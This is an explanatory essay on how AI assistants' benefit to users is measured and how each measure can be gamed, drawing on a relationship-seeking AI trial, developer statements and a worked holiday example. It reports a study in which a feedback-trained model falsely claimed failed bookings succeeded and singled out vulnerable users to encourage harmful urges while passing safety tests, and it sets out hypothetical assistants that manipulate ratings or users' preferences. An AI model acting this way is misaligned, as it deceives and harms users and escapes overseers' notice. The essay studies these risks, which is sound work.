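Some effects of an assistant appear only with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that were more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in becoming closer to the user, while the least was cold and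 formal. Each participant kept the same version throughout.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate how much people will keep liking relationship-seeking behaviour.

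The friendly versions were still rated more engaging at the end of the trial, so a developer choosing by engagingness would have made the same choice in week four as on day one. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions at any stage, so a developer who asked only "Was this helpful?" would have had no reason to choose a friendly one.

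Participants grew more attached to the AI even as its appeal faded. Each week, they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It increased over the month with all versions, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet participants felt less understood by the AI over the month, and this decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions.

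The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation (by 2.5 points out of 100), but that benefit shrank. At the end of the month, the friendly and formal versions did not differ measurably in their effects on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects, at least for a month of short conversations in a general population.

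The researchers also looked for people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. They measured wanting by each person's sadness at parting and liking by how likeable and engaging that person found the AI, then compared the two trends. Wanting and liking rose together for 45% of participants and fell together for 18%. For 23%, wanting grew while liking declined. That last figure covers everyone in the trial, including users of the coldest versions, and it needs some caution because sorting people by two noisy trends will put some of them in every group by chance. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics.

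Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. Most participants' attachment may have been of this kind. But the trial shows that a rise in attachment does not establish a benefit. It also shows a problem with comparing versions in a single session, when people can judge how charming an assistant is but can't report an effect that will take a month to develop.

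### What do developers say they are aiming for?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't want to maximise engagement. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than simply answer them. The company said it had changed how it used feedback after the sycophancy episode and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

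In the same statement, OpenAI says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful, and that people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. This is the familiar argument that choices are evidence of benefit. It is reasonable for someone who comes back every week to fix a spreadsheet, but weaker for companionship. Kirk's participants became more inclined to seek AI companionship without becoming any healthier or less lonely. If they acted on that inclination, their return visits would look the same in the log as the spreadsheet user's.

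Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy. It also says Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A person who wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming might not endorse relying on Claude in this way. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good.

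This standard is close to an informed version of remembered utility, since it depends on what people would say on reflection. But Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", which is nearer to an immediate rating. The two standards usually agree. They differed in Kirk's trial, where the friendlier AI improved people's mood after a conversation but not their health over the month. They could also differ when an AI honestly criticizes a business plan, which may leave the person feeling worse after the conversation but help them later.

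A statement of aims affects an assistant only through training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly to generate training examples and rank answers. This gives Claude guidance besides users' ratings. Flattery that a user enjoyed can rank low when answers are ranked by principles, although the model doing the ranking may misjudge what would help that user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the constitution.

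The evidence on what developers do in practice is mixed. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when users seemed to like the new version. Later that year, users who were fond of GPT-4o objected when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. According to Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, they missed it so much that the company quickly brought it back. Respect for users' choices is a good reason to let them keep a model they value, but their attachment doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

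Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was friendlier than the unadjusted model in their trial, though not quite as friendly as the version people became most attached to. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment in the rated Claude conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Neither trend proves that training on ratings caused it, and both end before Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026.

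## Can the three measures be combined, and how would each be gamed?

A system can use all three measures, but somebody has to decide which should take priority when they conflict. Combining them doesn't prevent gaming, because a system can raise each score without benefiting the person. It might even raise all three together by changing what the person likes.

### Three holidays

Suppose an assistant is choosing a holiday to suggest to someone with a free week. The numbers in the table are invented. The ratings are points of pleasure above neutral, and we assume the assistant can predict them perfectly.

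| Holiday | Pleasure each day | Total utility | Peak-end average | Clicks last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2, 9, 2, 8 | 21 | 8.5 | 4 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

A has the highest total utility, followed by B and then C. B has the highest peak-end average, followed by A and then C. C gets far more clicks than A or B.

The clicks are hard to interpret. The user may keep looking at photographs of a hotel they wouldn't enjoy, or they may know something the ratings leave out, such as that their sister lives nearby. Watching people's choices can't tell us what they want or what is best for them, according to *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of an essay about this problem in recommender systems by Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani.

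A and B are closer than their totals suggest. B lasts four days, and if each of the other three days, spent at home, is worth 5, B's total for the week is 36, one more than A's. The plain average also favours B, though only by 5.25 to 5. The peak-end average is only a rough guide to what the user will remember, since the rule has done poorly in studies of real holidays.

### Raising the score without improving the holiday

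An assistant trained to get clicks would start by showing C. With more training, it might learn to send price alerts at bedtime or warn that only two rooms are left. These messages could give the user an urge to keep checking C without making C any more pleasant. Counting bookings instead of clicks would exclude idle browsing, but it would reward the assistant for pressuring people to book.

This can happen even if the developer means well, as with the host who refills the bowl of chips. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has settled on keeping a few small bags, but the pantry gradually replaces them with more and larger ones.

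An assistant trained on momentary feelings would favour pleasures that demand nothing of the user. If the user hoped to learn to sail but the first lessons were cold and embarrassing, they would lower the week's total, and the assistant would replace them with afternoons by the pool. It could also change the user's reactions instead of the holiday, for example by leading them to expect a dreadful hotel so that an ordinary one might delight them. Over several years, it might even teach the user to love quiet weeks like C. A hedonist would not object if the pleasure was real, and many people try to become easier to please. But the assistant would have the same incentive to change someone who didn't want to change.

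The assistant could also distort the record without changing how the person feels. If it asked for ratings only on the second and fourth days of B, the average would be 8.5 instead of 5.25. Prompting at random moments prevents this.

The assistant could raise later ratings by adding a highlight. A party rated 9 on the last day of C would lift its peak-end average from 2 to 9, the highest of all, and its total from 14 to 21. This would also improve the holiday itself. But the assistant could reach the same average by bringing the user home from B after the second day. The peak and the end would both be 9, and the total would fall from 21 to 11. The user would lose two days, one of them excellent, to raise B's peak-end average by half a point. Real memories of holidays seem to depend more on the most memorable day than on the last one, so an assistant would probably learn to arrange one memorable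 day and neglect the others. It could also raise ratings by sending the user the best photographs an hour before the survey.

### When the system changes the judge

The assistant that taught its user to love quiet weeks changed the preferences behind the ratings it was trying to raise. Researchers worried about this in recommender systems before assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the concern to a 2022 analysis, which found that recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

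*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AI systems in general. In the usual mathematical model, a system takes a series of actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible under one fixed scoring rule. In the paper's model, the rule can change. At each step, the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they score what happens. The system's actions can change that state as well as the outside world, so the developer has to decide which state's scores to add up.

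| Target | Who scores each step | Closest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Momentary ratings, or clicks as they happen |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | A later verdict |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | A plan or choice made beforehand |

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three, the real-time total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Under final reward, converting Bob scores higher even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores every step. Initial reward protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it rewards the system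 for keeping him one and for converting him back if he ever has doubts.

The same could happen with a system that books one holiday a year. Suppose holiday A always gives the user 35 points. Holiday C gives 14 the first time, but it changes the user's tastes, so every later C gives 42. After four years, both plans total 140 points (4 × 35 and 14 + 3 × 42). From the fifth year, the plan that changes the user has the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however low the reward is at first. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it, such as clickbait, raises the reward immediately and loses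 users' trust only later.

The arithmetic can't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Meta-preferences are a useful test for a user who keeps clicking on C and wishes they could stop, but they work less well for Bob, who may be glad to be a believer once the system has converted him.

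Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find problems with all of them. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't want. Others are so restrictive that they may rule out useful help. Under the strictest target, a plan is acceptable only if every version of the person that could arise would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard.

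These examples are deliberately simple. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small safety-trained model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give the model a thumbs down if it mentioned the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

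In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked at average ratings would have seen nothing wrong. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

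The researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' background descriptions, which probably made these users easier to spot than real people would be. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to treat users differently according to how they give feedback, without anyone intending it.

### A weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the measures is to take a weighted average. They have different units, so suppose the developer first rescales each one to run from 0 for the worst holiday to 1 for the best.

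| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | **0.51** | 0.33 |
| Half on total utility, a quarter on each of the others | **0.62** | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Half on the peak-end average | 0.48 | **0.63** | 0.25 |
| Half on clicks | 0.37 | 0.43 | **0.50** |

Whichever measure gets half the weight determines which holiday wins, so the person who sets the weights is choosing the holiday, even though the formula looks like a compromise.

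Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on the rescaling. Suppose the developer adds a fourth holiday that gets two clicks and has six days at 4 followed by a day of food poisoning at −8. Nobody would recommend it, but its ending stretches the peak-end scale, which shrinks the difference between A and B on that scale. With equal weights, A now wins with 0.60 and B falls from first place to third, although neither holiday has changed. The developer could avoid this by fixing the scales in advance, but would then have to decide how many clicks are worth a point of pleasure.

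In practice, a company that earns money from clicks and bookings would set the weights, and it couldn't appeal to an agreed theory of what benefits users. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation, and they challenge the usual justification that these systems benefit people by satisfying their preferences. Letting users set the weights would be fairer, but few people adjust the controls they already have.

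More fundamentally, Kleinberg et al. object that methods for balancing several goals, such as a short drive and low fuel consumption, assume that the system has measured those goals. A click is at best evidence of what someone wants, and adding other imperfect evidence doesn't turn it into a measurement. They suggest using psychology to work out which state of mind would produce the observed behaviour.

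Several signals can help with this if some are more deliberate than others. Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook's feed, which ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The audit didn't find this bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, to which people respond more deliberately. This suggests that the feed had learned from automatic reactions that its users wouldn't endorse. Averaging clicks with stated preferences would have reduced the bias but not removed it. The holiday assistant should likewise find out why the user clicks on C before deciding how much those clicks should count.

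### One target, with limits

Another approach is to pursue one measure and use the others to rule out bad options. Uğurel and Yabe's system does this by applying its rules for withholding recommendations, then picking the outing with the highest conventional recommendation score among those that pass.

Suppose the holiday assistant maximises clicks, subject to a minimum total utility.

| Minimum total | Holidays that pass | Recommendation |
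|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | C |
| 20 | A, B | B |
| 30 | A | A |
| 40 | None | None |

A limit that excludes only holidays people would be better off without makes no difference here, because even C is mildly pleasant. A limit on how far a holiday can fall below the best alternative would exclude C if it were set at, say, 15 points. Limits have an advantage over a weighted sum, because extra clicks can't make up for failing a limit. But the choice of limit can determine the result, just as the choice of weights did. A system that optimizes hard for its target will also tend to choose options that barely pass, including some that pass only because it has overestimated them.

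Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the strictest of Carroll and colleagues' targets too conservative because it would often recommend inaction, and they regard some influence as unavoidable. They propose a system that would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits meant to deal with changing preferences. One restricts how far the system may shift the person's preferences and beliefs. Another restricts conflict between different kinds of preference, from immediate wants to lasting values. For example, the person might want a lazy week but also think of themselves as someone who visits their family. A third requires that the person, looking back, would not much prefer a readily available alternative.

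The third limit has the same weakness as final reward. The person looking back has the preferences they ended up with, which the system may have shaped, so Bob would pass the test. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but much depends on how strict it is, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. Their target also includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, but they don't say how to weigh one against the other. They present the proposal as a sketch to build on and have not tested it.

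### A different measure for each kind of decision

A developer could also use whichever measure suits the decision instead of combining them. If the user is exhausted and wants a rest, total utility seems right and the assistant should suggest A. If the trip is the user's last with an elderly father, the memory may matter more, which favours B. If the user says "Book C, I want to be near my sister", the assistant should book C, since an instruction has an authority that a click lacks.

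This is closer to how a sensible friend would choose, but the assistant has to know what kind of decision it is facing. Knowing that the decision is about a holiday isn't enough, because the same person can want a rest in March and an adventure in August. In Shirali's chatbot example, a student who wants to learn may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer who wants a quick answer benefits from a short one. A long conversation can therefore be a good or a bad sign, and the assistant can't tell which from a log of lengths.

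The bigger problem is that whoever classifies the decision also chooses the measure used to judge it. A company whose customers remember their trips fondly but were bored for most of them could describe every holiday as "making memories". It could also encourage customers to think of their holidays that way, so that their own stated purpose would favour remembered utility, the measure on which the company does best. A developer can reduce this risk by asking customers their purpose before showing them any options, then judging the result by their answer.

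### Asking when the measures disagree

The assistant could treat disagreement among the measures as a sign that it doesn't know enough. It might tell the user that they keep looking at C but would probably enjoy A more from day to day and remember B more fondly, then ask what they want from the trip. Kleinberg et al. make a related suggestion for engagement data. When people's automatic and deliberate responses to something differ, a system has more reason to doubt that their behaviour shows what they want.

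Asking makes sense when the stakes are high compared with the trouble of answering. If there is an even chance that someone who clicks on C would prefer A after thinking about it, booking C without asking loses them an expected 10.5 points (half of 21). Avoiding that loss is well worth a minute spent on a question. For a three-minute song, the question could be more of a nuisance than a bad choice.

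The answer will depend partly on how the question is asked. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. An assistant could favour B by mentioning it last or describing its best day in detail. Some people would also rather not be asked. In a fictional company meeting written by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive objects to making users reflect on their lives, because "sometimes people just want to indulge".

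But a system that asks the person only when the three measures disagree may miss the worst failures. The converted Bob clicks on conspiracy theories, enjoys them and approves of them afterwards, so his measures agree, but they agree because the system has changed him. To catch such cases, a developer needs evidence that the system hasn't influenced, such as what the person said they wanted before they started using it, or how similar people fare without it.

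### What the extra evidence costs

The holiday assistant knew how every day would feel. A real one would have to learn this from people's reports, which are much harder to collect than clicks. Schnabel et al. (2020) describe the basic trade-off in recommender systems. When a system collects signals passively, users make no effort but have little control over what it uses. Rating items gives them a say but takes work.

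To test what it takes to collect several signals together, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked people for immediate and delayed ratings of AI assistants and used a browser extension to record the websites they visited in between. These records showed people comparing options and checking other sources, which helped explain why some ratings changed. But the researchers didn't train an assistant on the combined signals, so the study can't show whether using them would lead to better recommendations.

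The eight participants received $40 and could earn up to $100 in total for work that included a daily diary. Even so, they didn't give both sets of ratings for most of the recorded conversations. The extension also missed conversations on phones. A company that asked as much of unpaid users would probably get answers from only a small and unusual group.

The extension had to read people's conversations and emails to know when to ask. To limit the intrusion, the researchers kept browsing records on each person's computer and asked permission each time they wanted to see part of them, covering only the period between the conversation and the related email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Protecting privacy may make a system less accurate. In a test on 200 sample conversations, a model that the researchers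 hosted themselves identified the topic correctly 77% of the time, compared with 84% for a small OpenAI model that would have required sending the text to another company.

Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying a small sample and using the results to interpret everyone else's behaviour. If middle-aged snackers in the sample regretted their Doritos and teenage athletes didn't, the smart pantry could treat the two groups differently. This takes less effort than surveying everyone, but the system needs to know which group each person belongs to. Facebook, for example, would need data on the race or religion of people's friends to correct the bias in its feed. The holiday assistant also can't learn from group averages whether a particular user would rather have A or B.

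More detailed records can also make gaming easier. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model used information about people's characters to identify whom it could manipulate. If an assistant's records show that someone tends to regret trips they book late at night, it could hold back its offers until morning, or it could exploit the pattern by sending them at midnight.
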